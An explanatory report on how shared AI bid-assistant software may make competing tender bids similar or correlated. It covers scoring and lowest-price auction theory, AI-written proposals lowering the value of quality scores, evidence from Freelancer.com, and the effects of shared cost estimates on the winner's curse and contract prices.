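# Shared AI bid assistants and the risk of similar or tacitly coordinated bids

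## How tenders are won and what AI bid assistants do

A bid assistant is software that helps a firm win contracts. It may search for tenders, draft the proposal, estimate what the work will cost or help choose the price. Firms have used databases and spreadsheets for these jobs for decades, and since 2023 vendors have been rebuilding such products around large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and a vendor can sell one product to every firm in a trade, so businesses that compete for the same contract may now prepare their bids with the same software. Buyers rely on bidders to decide separately, and shared software makes that somewhat less certain. It might make bids read alike, raise what buyers pay or leave traces that look like the work of a cartel. Governments in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies,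 spend about 13% of GDP through public procurement, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

A tender begins when a buyer, such as a town that wants its parks mowed, publishes a description of the work, the conditions a supplier must meet, a deadline and the rule for choosing the winner. American agencies call these documents a solicitation; other buyers often call them a request for proposals, or RFP. Each interested firm submits a bid without seeing anyone else's. The bid usually contains written answers to the buyer's questions as well as a price. After the deadline the buyer rejects the bids that fail the conditions, ranks the rest and awards the contract. Losing bidders generally get some feedback. In the Scottish Government's *Public procurement*, a survey of suppliers from autumn 2024, one firm complained that it often learned only its own price score and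 the winner's. Such feedback does little to help a firm write better bids, but it often lets firms that regularly bid against each other work out something about each other's prices.

Preparing a bid takes many hours. AutogenAI, which sells bid-writing software, commissioned a 2025 survey of 511 bid professionals, *New Research Exposes AI Access Gap in Bid Writing*, which put the average at 87.4 hours per tender. Only 35% of that time went on writing, and the rest went on understanding the documents and checking compliance. *RFP Response Trends & Benchmarks* (2026), from Loopio, another software vendor, gives 33 hours for a mostly North American sample. Some firms don't bid because of the effort. Of 88 Scottish firms that had never bid for a public contract, 19 told the Scottish Government that they lacked the resources to prepare a bid.

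Buyers choose winners in two main ways. In a sealed-bid lowest-price auction, each firm submits one secret price, and the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid. In a scoring auction, the bid with the best combined score for price and quality wins. Suppose a buyer gives up to 60 points for quality and 40 for price. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and any other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Firm A asks £100,000 and gets 45 for quality. Firm B asks £110,000 and gets 50. A scores 85 in total and B scores 86.4, so B wins with the higher price. B could have asked for a little over £114,000 and still won. Its five extra quality points let it charge up to about £14,000 more than A, which is why firms pay for help with writing their answers.

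### Why firms bid above cost

A firm that bids exactly its cost makes no profit if it wins. A higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. In a lowest-price auction, this trade-off can be calculated exactly.

Suppose n firms bid, and each firm's cost of doing the job could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. (Read the unit as a million pounds if that helps.) One firm's cost has no bearing on another's. Each firm knows its own cost and, of the others' costs, only the range. The buyer will pay at most 1. Economists look for a bidding rule that no firm would want to abandon so long as the others keep to it. Here a firm with cost c bids

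b = c + (1 − c)/n

To see why, suppose all the rivals follow this rule and ask what one firm with cost c should do. A rival with cost t bids t + (1 − t)/n. That is higher than b exactly when t is greater than (nb − 1)/(n − 1), and since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability n(1 − b)/(n − 1). The firm has to beat all n − 1 rivals, so its chance of winning is that probability raised to the power n − 1. Its expected profit is

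(b − c) × (n(1 − b)/(n − 1))^(n − 1)

A higher bid raises the profit on the job but lowers the chance of winning it. The profit multiplied by the chance of winning is greatest when 1 − b = (n − 1)(b − c), and solving for b recovers the rule.

With five bidders, a firm whose cost is 0.2 should bid 0.36, which wins 41% of the time and gives an expected profit of about 0.066. A bid of 0.25 would win 77% of the time, but the expected profit would fall to 0.039. A bid of 0.5 would win only 15% of the time, for an expected profit of 0.046.

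The lowest of n evenly spread costs averages 1/(n + 1), and the firm with that cost adds a markup (the amount by which a bid exceeds the bidder's expected cost) that also averages 1/(n + 1). So the buyer pays 2/(n + 1) on average, half of it cost and half markup. This price is 0.33 with five bidders and 0.67 with two. It is the competitive level, meaning the price that results when each bidder maximises its own profit in a single auction. A markup is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing, and neither is a large markup when there are few bidders.

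If all five firms form a ring, they choose one member to bid 1, and the other four bid higher or don't bid. The buyer then pays 1 instead of 0.33, and only its price ceiling keeps the ring from asking for more.

Bid assistants could help buyers. If cheaper drafting brings in firms that used to stay away, and the number of bidders rises from three to five, the competitive price under the formula drops from 0.5 to 0.33. Any harm from shared tools has to be weighed against this large gain.

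The assumption that each firm knows its own cost is false for most real contracts. A builder has to estimate what a job will cost, and the firm that underestimates most is the most likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Sensible bidders add an extra margin to protect themselves. The margin they need depends on how accurate their estimates are and how similar their errors are to their rivals'.

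### Similar, correlated, coordinated

People use the phrase "similar bids" for several different things, and much confusion about shared software comes from running them together.

Similar bids are bids that resemble each other in text or price, whatever the cause. For example, two gardening firms might each bid £48,000 to mow the same parks, without knowing each other's price, because they pay the same local wage and hire the same machines. A well-informed market ought to produce bids like these, and the buyer loses nothing.

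Bids are correlated if they tend to be high or low together even after accounting for the known features of each job. Detecting this requires data from many tenders. Suppose the same two firms bid on twenty parks, and the size of the park, the slope and the season explain most of the variation in price. When one firm's bid for a park is unexpectedly high, the other's is too. Both may rely on a price guide with an outdated figure for fuel. Correlated bids need not be close, since they would still rise and fall together if one firm always bid 10% more than the other.

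Tacit coordination keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each firm expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Suppose three coach companies bid against each other every month for much the same school routes. Each could win next month's route by lowering its price slightly, but expects the other two to respond with low bids for the rest of the year. So, without communicating, all three keep bidding £400 a day for routes that would go for £330 if they never expected to compete again.

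Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders on who wins or at what price. For example, the managers of three coach companies might meet and agree whose turn it is to win, and the other two would then submit deliberately high bids to make the tender look competitive. A careful ring can make its losing bids look very different from the winning one, so bids in a rigged tender may be less similar than bids in an honest one. Whether firms have made an agreement by delegating their pricing to the same tool is a separate, legal question.

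### One tender, three jobs

A bid assistant can help with three parts of the reasoning above. Estimating software calculates c, the firm's cost. Pricing software estimates the chance of winning at each possible b. Writing software raises the quality score where there is one. Some products do only one of these jobs, but the newer ones combine them. GovDash, an American company, sells a combined product to firms that bid for US federal contracts, and describes it in enough detail to show how a tender moves through it.

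Suppose a US federal agency wants a contractor to maintain the grounds of a large site. According to GovDash's *Dash, the AI for Government Contractors*, software agents search SAM.gov, the US government's site for contract notices, and other public portals on a schedule the bidder sets, and return the tenders that fit. The bidder uploads the solicitation. GovDash (2026) said at launch that within a couple of minutes the software extracts the estimated value, the contract length, the types of worker required and any price ceiling or government estimate in the documents.

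GovDash's Pricer software then estimates the cost. It divides the job into work packages and assigns workers, materials and hours to each. It also infers materials not listed in the solicitation. In the company's example, it adds mowing equipment to a grounds-maintenance contract. It multiplies the hours by the firm's direct wage rates and applies the firm's own allowance for overheads and benefits (the "wrap rate") to calculate a cost to the government. The figure excludes profit at this stage, in line with federal cost accounting rules. Staff can change any of the hours and assignments.

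To choose a price, a firm has to look beyond its own costs, and contractors call this work price-to-win analysis. GovDash's *Price to Win Tools for Government Contractors July 2026* (2026), a comparison in which the company ranks its own product first, defines it as estimating the bid with the best probability of winning, given the competition, the buyer's budget and market rates. But a firm needs to know its chance of winning at each price, so that it can weigh that chance against the profit. The bid most likely to win would be close to zero. GovDash's software retrieves past award data on the incumbent contractor and lets the team test several prices against the same cost structure. Galorath, which makes cost-estimating software, says its "Competitive Bid Agent" also takes the customer's cost model, simulates competitors' behaviour and award patterns, and returns a range of viable pricing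 strategies. According to both vendors, a person picks the final price.

Drafting, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI in bidding, comes after the other steps or alongside them. GovDash's software builds an outline from the requirements and drafts sections inside Microsoft Word. In *Do AI bid-writers actually work for public sector bidding?*, written for the procurement data firm Tussell, Pollard (2026) observed that most such tools are drafting aids and cannot write and submit a compliant bid from end to end. He also warned that easier drafting tempts firms to bid for more contracts than they should. The Cabinet Office, which issues procurement policy for the UK's central government, has told buyers to expect more bids.

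### What rivals may have in common

Two firms that "use the same AI" may share a great deal or very little. The most basic thing they can share is the base model, the general language model underneath one or more products. Dedicatted, for instance, offers a drafting agent on Amazon's cloud marketplace that runs on general models such as Anthropic's Claude. Another vendor's product may use the same model, and so may a bidder who opens a chatbot. These firms would share the model's typical phrasing and estimates of how long a job takes, even without a common supplier of bidding software.

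The vendor's software runs on top of that, with its own method for dividing up a job and its own defaults. Many bidders can share the same vendor. AutogenAI's *Trusted to Win*, a marketing document from November 2025, claims that half of the UK government's 39 Strategic Suppliers are customers, though the figure must be approximate. Strategic Suppliers are large contractors that the Cabinet Office monitors directly. They run hospitals and maintain infrastructure, and some of them presumably bid for the same contracts. AutogenAI's software writes proposals, so the claim is not evidence about how these companies set their prices.

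A tool retrieves both private and public data. Vendors take care to keep each customer's private data separate. GovDash states that it never trains models on customers' data or shares it between customers, and Galorath promises similar isolation. If they keep to this, one bidder's wage rates can't leak into another's estimate. But all bidders have access to the same public data. Price-to-win tools draw on the same federal award records, and contractors of every size can consult the government's free database of awarded labour rates. That database covers only one family of contracts and, according to GovDash, can lag the market by a year or more, so firms that benchmark against it share the same lag.

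Competing bidders may also use similar prompts or templates, either because they rely on a vendor's standard ones or because they write their own from the same solicitation. Pollard sensibly advises firms to tie their prompts closely to the question and the evaluation criteria, but competitors who follow this advice will write nearly the same prompts.

The layers matter because they affect different parts of the bid. Suppose the software allots 4,000 hours of labour a year to the grounds-keeping job. One firm pays $25 an hour and multiplies by 1.6 for its overheads, which makes $160,000. Its rival pays $27 and multiplies by 1.5, which makes $162,000. The firms keep their rates private and share only the hours estimate. If the job really takes 3,600 hours, both estimates are about 11% too high, and isolating each firm's data would not have prevented the error. Staff who know the work might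 well correct the figure, since they are free to edit it, but how often they do so is a separate question.

### How many bidders use these tools

There is little official evidence on how many suppliers use AI to write bids. In the Scottish Government survey, 60 of 253 suppliers with bidding experience (24%) had used AI to help generate tender responses or were considering it. Actual use was therefore lower than 24%, though it has surely risen since the fieldwork ended in November 2024. Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) shows that the share of Swedish firms with ten or more employees using some form of AI for any purpose rose from 25.2% in 2024 to 35.0% in 2025.

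Researchers have estimated AI use from text itself rather than from what firms report, though in documents other than bids. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated how much of the text in consumer complaints, company press releases and job advertisements was written or modified by a language model. Among small organisations advertising jobs on LinkedIn, the estimated share was 14.1% for firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. If bidding follows the same pattern, young firms will use AI most heavily.

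Most recent figures on AI use in bidding come from companies with something to sell. Loopio, which sells response software and ran its survey with the proposal managers' trade association, found that 79% of 1,533 respondents had used generative AI on RFPs in 2025, up from 34% in 2023. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot led with 57% each, and 43% used AI inside specialised RFP software. AutogenAI's survey, also from 2025, found that only 34% of bid professionals had access to AI at all. The surveys used different samples and questions, but each result also suits the company that published it, since Loopio can point to near-universal use and AutogenAI to a large unmet demand. AutogenAI also reports that win rates rose by an average of 22% among teams that use AI. Loopio's respondents did not list better win rates as a key benefit. This is not very surprising, because each contract has one winner,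 so if all the bidders in a tender adopt the same improvement, their average win rate does not change.

Narrower surveys had similar results to Loopio's. Cerulli, a research firm that serves the fund industry, found in *AI Adoption at Institutional Asset Managers Accelerates* (2026) that 81% of institutional sales and service teams use AI to write and refine RFP content, though their business is very different from road repairs or school meals. Plexico (2026), in *What the 17th Annual Deltek GovCon Clarity Industry Study Means*, reported that 90% of US government contractors use AI somewhere in their business, not necessarily for bidding, and that only 5% regard their use as fully developed. The survey covered 917 contractors, according to Deltek (2026), which employs Plexico and sells software to such firms.

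None of these figures separately measures the use of AI for pricing. Loopio's list of ten uses ranges from generating answers (62%) and editing (57%) to onboarding new staff, but does not include setting prices. The closest use listed is recommending proposal strategy. The figures also do not record which firms bid in the same tender, so it remains unknown how often competitors for a contract use the same tool to set their prices.

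The chance that bidders share a pricing tool depends heavily on the missing number, the share of firms that price with each tool. As a rough calculation, suppose five bidders choose their tools independently. If 5% of firms in the trade price with a given tool, the chance that at least two of the five use it is about 2%. If 20% do, it is 26%, and at 45%, roughly the share that Loopio's figures imply for ChatGPT on RFP work of any kind, it is 74%. Firms in one trade probably don't choose independently, since they go to the same conferences and hire each other's staff, and that would raise the chances. Buyers could find out some of this. Since March 2024 a Cabinet Office notice has allowed UK central government bodies to ask bidders whether they used AI on a submission, as Pollard explains. The question he describes covers AI assistance in general, so a buyer who wanted to know about shared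 pricing would have to ask which product the firm used and whether it played any part in the price.

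## Similar proposal text and what it does to quality scores

Firms use AI more often for writing than for any other bidding task, so competitors are most likely to share a tool when they draft proposal text. Similar answers do not in themselves harm the buyer. But buyers mark written answers to learn who will do the work well, and in a scoring auction those marks help decide who wins and how much the winner can charge.

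### Why the drafts come out alike

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the text so far, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If two gardening firms paste the same tender and marking criteria into the same model, it starts both drafts from the same probabilities. The drafts won't match word for word, because the picks are random, but they will tend to make the same points in much the same order.

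How alike the drafts are depends on how widely the model spreads probability across possible answers, and training narrows that spread. Developers train models on much the same public text, then tune them on people's judgements of which answers are better. This tuning makes the answers most judges like more likely and unusual ones rarer. Different companies do this in similar ways, and some may train on text that other companies' models wrote, so a firm that switches to another model is unlikely to get a very different draft.

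The buyer's own wording also makes proposals similar. A town might ask how bidders will keep the parks mowed when staff are ill, and add that a top answer names a deputy, describes a pool of trained cover and promises a daily report. Any competent answer will then include all three, whether a person or a model writes it. A vague tender gives bidders even less detail to work with, and buyers use AI too. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton describe a field experiment that offered randomly chosen employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers spent 44% less time writing, and their posts were more generic and less informative.

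A firm can make its draft different by adding its own material, such as named staff, past jobs and what it saw on a site visit. Small firms may have little of this available. In *Slowing Down Public Sector AI Adoption*, Jaffer, a British procurement professional writing in a personal capacity, expects most small bidders to rely on the same tools and worries that buyers will see a narrower range of ideas.

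### How much sameness researchers have measured

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions to 25 language models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and scored how closely the lists for two answers matched. Unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models was almost as high, at 0.71 to 0.82. The example most like a bid was a request for a short description of a range of phone cases. Two models from different companies, one Chinese and one American, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

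These numbers overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated texts make a poor comparison, because any two answers to one question share a topic and a format. They examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the correction. In their own test with 15 newer models, 604 of 750 metaphors for time involved a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which suggests that a bidder can get a less typical draft by asking for one.

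Neither team collected answers written by people, so their results can't show how much more alike AI-written bids are than bids ten people would write from the same criteria. That difference matters to anyone who treats shared wording as a sign of a cartel.

Grant applications are closer to tenders, because applicants compete for money on the strength of a written proposal. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained every proposal, funded or not, that two large American universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They also used the public abstracts of all awards the two agencies made in that period. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each abstract a model had written, and measured how much the abstract differed from work the agency had funded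 the year before. In all four sets of data, proposals with more AI text were less distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use went with a drop in an abstract's distinctiveness rank of about 5 points out of 100 among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. The study compared proposals by the same researcher, so the result doesn't merely reflect less original researchers using more AI.

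To test whether smoother wording alone explained the drop in distinctiveness, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the projects themselves were more conventional when researchers leaned on AI. This is still a correlation, and perhaps researchers find it easier to use AI on a conventional project. Heavier AI use was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher at NIH and with no detectable difference at NSF. The effects are modest. Qian and colleagues measured how closely proposals resembled past winners, but not how closely rival proposals resembled each other.

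### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on how buyers respond to AI-written proposals comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs, each worth $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, the site gave paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

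Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, with extra weight on whether the worker had read the job post and responded to it. Text pasted from another application earned no credit for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Afterwards, it had the same effect as a $14.85 cut. This comparison understates the fall, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point of tailoring dropped from about $9.20 to $3.30.

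Employers had good reason to stop paying for tailored proposals. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When workers used the site's AI tool, proposals that took longer scored lower on average, and a high score no longer predicted a good result. Even in the earlier period, workers spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing their reply. A formal tender answer contains much more that a buyer can check, such as a staffing plan, so tender text may lose its value more slowly.

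To work out who would lose, Galdin and Silbert modelled the site as a scoring auction, fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Better coders tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers did slightly better overall because lower prices more than made up for weaker workers, and the workers bore the loss. On the real site, proposals still carried some information.

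Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same site. They measured tailoring differently, by the overlap in keywords between proposal and job post. After the AI tool arrived, the link between tailoring and employer replies weakened by 52%. People who had written poorly before gained most from the tool. The link also weakened by 36% for proposals written without the tool, so workers who did their own tailoring lost part of the reward. Workers sent over 75% of the AI drafts within a minute of requesting them.

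Employers looked harder at work history, and price did not become the main factor in either study. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply from the employer grew by 22%. Galdin and Silbert found that employers were about as sensitive to price as before, and that the lowest bidder won 16% of awarded jobs, down from 24%, though it also had twice as many rivals. A public buyer has much less freedom to give work history more weight, because it publishes its scoring rule before the bids arrive.

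### When quality scores bunch together

In the earlier tender with 60 points for quality and 40 for price, B's written answers earned 50 points and A's earned 45, so B could charge up to about £114,000 and still beat A's bid of £100,000. Suppose that neither firm used AI, that A can do the job for £90,000, and that B's more experienced crew raises its cost to £98,000. Even if A gave up all its profit and bid £90,000, B could still win at £102,000 and make £4,000, because its five extra quality points let it raise its price by more than the £8,000 difference in costs.

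Now both firms use a bid assistant and write excellent answers. A scores 54 for quality and B scores 55. If A bids £100,000, B has to bid less than £102,600 to win. If A bids £90,000, B has to bid less than £92,400, which is below its cost. B can therefore no longer win if A bids that low, although neither crew has changed. Quality still carries 60% of the points, but the firms now differ by one point on quality and by several on price, so price decides the award.

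The buyer loses little in this tender. It pays less and gets the ordinary crew, and if the original marks were right, the two bids were nearly equal. The greater harm comes later, when B stops paying for experienced staff because it sees that they no longer win contracts.

All this assumes that the first set of marks was right. A's crew may have been just as good as B's, and A may simply have written badly. In that case the assistant has corrected an error, and B had been able to charge more because it wrote better. The argument therefore depends on whether bidders who wrote well also did better work before the assistant was available. On Freelancer.com they did, at least for small coding jobs, but many public contracts are for work in which writing ability says very little about how well a bidder will do the job.

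Quality marks can lose their value even when they don't bunch together. Galdin and Silbert note that tailoring scores on Freelancer.com spread out, partly because some workers used AI and others didn't. A buyer can still use marks like these to separate bidders, but learns little from them about the bidders' work. A buyer with a fixed scoring rule would go on paying for higher marks, and a firm with better software but an average crew could collect the £14,000 that used to reward the experienced crew.

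### More responses, and from whom

Buyers have begun to complain about the number of AI-written responses they receive. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser on AI at the US Department of Transportation, told a conference in October 2026 that the department used to get perhaps 10 responses to a request for information or proposals and now gets 500, because "everybody puts it in a chatbot" (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). This is an official's rough figure, and it includes requests for information, which are non-binding market research. The increase on Freelancer.com is better documented, with the average job drawing 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards.

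Some of the extra bidders may be firms that buyers want. *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the OECD has warned about contracts that attract only one bid, and some of the Scottish firms that had never bid for public work blamed a lack of resources. AI can help such firms most when their weakness is the writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, shows that essays improved substantially after ChatGPT, particularly those of international applicants, but that readers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written.

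Freelancer.com offers some direct evidence on entry. Workers who had never been hired through the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards, and the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108. Other things changed over those years, and Cui and colleagues found no change in winning bids in the five months after the AI tool arrived. They also found no large rise in applications, possibly because the site limits how many a worker can send each month. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one, so they considered only about five of the 34 extra applications.

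There seems to be no count of firms that started bidding for public contracts because AI made it cheaper. The buyer's gain from any extra bidders depends heavily on how many there were already. Under the formula for lowest-price auctions, a second bidder lowers the expected price from the buyer's ceiling of 1 to 0.67, while an eleventh lowers it from 0.18 to 0.17. A school that gets a second bid for its catering contract therefore benefits greatly, while a department that gets 500 bids mostly has more to read.

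### Other ways to judge bidders

In a request for information, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement noted that generative AI makes polished and technically accurate proposals easy to produce, and asked industry which evaluation methods would separate "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from generated text. Other agencies may use AI to help evaluate proposals. Wilkinson reports that a Defense Department request for proposals reserved the right to use it to summarise bids, check compliance and highlight strengths and risks, with officials making all final decisions. The United States has no federal rule on such use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Such software reduces reading time, but it can't identify differences between firms that their proposals don't show.

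Interviews and demonstrations can help evaluators tell bidders apart when their proposal text is similar. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from the business school where Galdin teaches, Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of the work before committing to the rest. A paid trial like this would suit mowing or software contracts, but not building a bridge.

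These methods cost a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one. Suppose a demonstration takes four days of staff time at £400 a day, and a firm wins one tender in five. It then spends £8,000 on demonstrations for each contract it wins. That is most of the profit on a £100,000 contract with a 10% margin, but it hardly matters on a £5 million contract. Buyers can limit the burden by inviting only the top three bidders, but they would choose those three on their written answers, so a good small firm with an ordinary proposal may never reach the interview.

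References and past contracts are much harder to fake and easier to provide for firms that have them, but newcomers don't. Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on work history may favour established workers over new entrants. A buyer that responds to AI-written bids by asking for three similar contracts in the past five years could easily shut out the firms that the assistants helped to bid.

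Length limits put almost no burden on small firms. Proposals written with the AI tool on Freelancer.com averaged 155 words, against 89 for all proposals before ChatGPT, so there is some padding to cut. A limit gives evaluators less to read, but a model can write a polished short answer as easily as a long one, so the marks will be no more informative.

Buyers can also drop points altogether, as 18F's *How to evaluate bids and proposals*, a guide by current and former US federal employees, recommends. Evaluators instead write down the strengths and weaknesses of each bid's technical approach, staffing and similar experience, and use these notes to justify their choice. This prevents a gap between 54 and 55 from deciding the award, but the method takes too long to use on 500 bids.

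Jaffer thinks a ban on AI would be ineffective and proposes, among other things, that bidders confirm that they have checked everything the tool wrote and that it forms a firm offer. This would require little more than careful reading from an honest small firm, and it would make it riskier for any firm to promise what it can't deliver. If B's proposal names its experienced crew and the contract holds B to that, A's assistant can still write an equally good paragraph, but A would then have to hire the people.

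## Shared cost estimates

A firm bidding for a contract must commit to a price before it knows what the work will cost. When competitors estimate costs separately, the winner tends to be a firm that underestimated them, a problem known as the winner's curse. If all the firms use the same estimate, they make the same error and the winner's curse disappears. This should help buyers on average, but it also makes large errors more likely to end up in the contract price.

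### Five estimates or one

Suppose a job will cost 100 whichever of five firms does it, but no firm knows this. Each firm's estimate is right on average, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two in three estimates fall between 90 and 110. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five estimates averages 88.4, because the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

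Naive bidders take their estimates at face value and add a normal profit, say 5. The firm with the lowest estimate wins and, on average, bids 93.4 and loses 6.6, even if it is no worse at estimating than the others. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this effect in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), after oil companies had earned disappointing returns on offshore leases won at auction.

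Careful bidders add more, and the right amount can be calculated. Suppose a firm knows nothing about the cost beyond its own estimate, and its four rivals each add an amount k to theirs. The firm considers adding a instead. If its error is e, it beats a given rival whenever that rival's error is greater than e + a − k, and it then earns e + a. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. Averaged over the firm's possible errors, its expected profit is

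E[(e + a) × (1 − F(e + a − k))^4]

No firm gains by departing from k if this expression is greatest at a = k. With five bidders, k is then about 1.55 standard deviations, or 15.5. Of this, 11.6 offsets the winner's curse and nearly 4 is profit, so the buyer pays 103.8 on average.

If all five firms instead use one estimate, no more accurate than before, a firm learns nothing about its error from winning, so it needs no allowance for the winner's curse. If the firms' costs are the same and each knows that the others have the same figure, rivals will undercut any bid above the estimate, and the price falls to the estimate. The price averages 100, but it is 88 when the estimate is 88 and 112 when the estimate is 112.

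| Average price paid | Separate estimates | One shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive bidders, who add 5 | 93.4 (winner loses 6.6) | 105 (winner earns 5) |
| Careful bidders who know what their rivals know | 103.8 (winner earns 3.8) | 100 (winner breaks even) |
| Careful bidders who don't realise they share an estimate | – | 115.5 (winner earns 15.5) |

Sharing lowers the price if bidders were careful to begin with and raises it if they were naive, though a market in which every winner loses money can't last long. The bottom row is the worrying one, because firms that still protect themselves against a winner's curse they no longer face all add an unnecessary 15.5. Firms would probably learn from buyers' feedback in time, since a firm that finds its rivals' bids always very close to its own has a reason to cut its margin.

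### Why sharing can help the buyer

The buyer's gain in the middle row is 3.8 rather than 15.5, because most of the careful bidder's allowance only cancels out a low estimate. Firms lose the profit they earn from information their rivals lack. A firm with an estimate of 88 can bid well above it when the others probably have higher estimates and won't bid close to it, but it can't do this when they all have the same estimate of 88.

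Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, proved a more general result for auctions in which one bidder's high estimate makes high estimates by the others more likely. A seller in such an auction can expect a higher price if it commits to publishing everything it knows about the item, good or bad. In a tender the roles are reversed, so a buyer that always publishes its own cost estimate should expect to pay less.

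There is some evidence that shared cost estimates make bids more similar. *The impact of public information on bidding in highway procurement auctions* (De Silva, Dunne and colleagues, 2008) compares Oklahoma, which started releasing its engineers' cost estimates for road projects, with Texas, which had released them all along. After the change, average bids in Oklahoma fell relative to Texas, and fell further on projects whose costs were more uncertain for all bidders. Bids in the same auction also moved closer together, so in this case more similar bids accompanied lower prices.

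A shared bid assistant differs somewhat from a published estimate, however. In Milgrom and Weber's model, bidders receive the public information in addition to their own, but a firm that stops estimating and accepts the software's figure no longer has information of its own. If the five firms averaged their separate estimates, the error would have a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 10 for one shared estimate.

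The result also depends on the firms having the same costs. Suppose each firm's cost is 95 plus a private amount that could lie anywhere between 0 and 10. If the firms share a correct estimate of the common part, the cheapest firm wins. Its cost averages 96.7 and the buyer pays 98.3, by the formula for lowest-price auctions in the introduction. The winner earns the remaining markup of 1.7 because it is cheaper than its rivals, so sharing an estimate doesn't remove it. If the firms estimate the common part separately, with the same error of 10 as before, the winner is usually the firm with the lowest estimate, and its cost is only about 1 below the average firm's. Sharing therefore helps the buyer find the cheapest firm, provided the firms put in their own wages and overheads.

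### Errors that different models share

Firms may make similar errors even if they buy different products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and on screening CVs. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. Firms that each pick one of the best models may therefore end up with similar errors.

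Forecasting is closer to cost estimating than an exam is, because the answer is unknown when the model gives it. Spiro (2026) found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of different models. If cost errors behaved the same way, an error with a standard deviation of 10 would consist of a common part of about 8.8 and a part specific to each firm of about 4.7. The lowest of five estimates would average 94.5 instead of 88.4, careful bidders would add 7.3 to their estimates instead of 15.5, and the buyer would pay 101.8. Averaging all five estimates would reduce the standard deviation only from 10 to 9.1.

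This is an extrapolation, since nobody seems to have measured how closely AI cost estimates for the same job agree. Firms' estimates would be less correlated where their estimators correct the software's figures, or where the software works mainly from a firm's own records, as some products do.

### When the shared figure is wrong

Competition corrects overestimates much better than underestimates. If a job should cost 100 and the shared software estimates 115, a firm that works out the correct cost can underbid the others and win. If the software estimates 85, that firm bids 100 or more and loses. When firms make separate estimates, a bid based on an underestimate stands well below the rest, which warns the buyer. If a shared estimate makes every bid 15% too low, the buyer doesn't get that warning.

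A firm does have a reason to check the software's estimate. Suppose four firms bid the estimate and a fifth visits the site to learn the true cost. The fifth firm bids just under the others when the estimate is too high and stays out when it is too low, earning an average of about 4% of the job's value per tender. The other four now win only the jobs that the software has underestimated and lose about 8% on each, so the winner's curse returns. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than about 4% of the job's value, which is £4,000 on a £100,000 contract but only £200 on a £5,000 one. Shared errors are therefore likely to last longest on small contracts, where a bid assistant also saves the most effort relative to the price.

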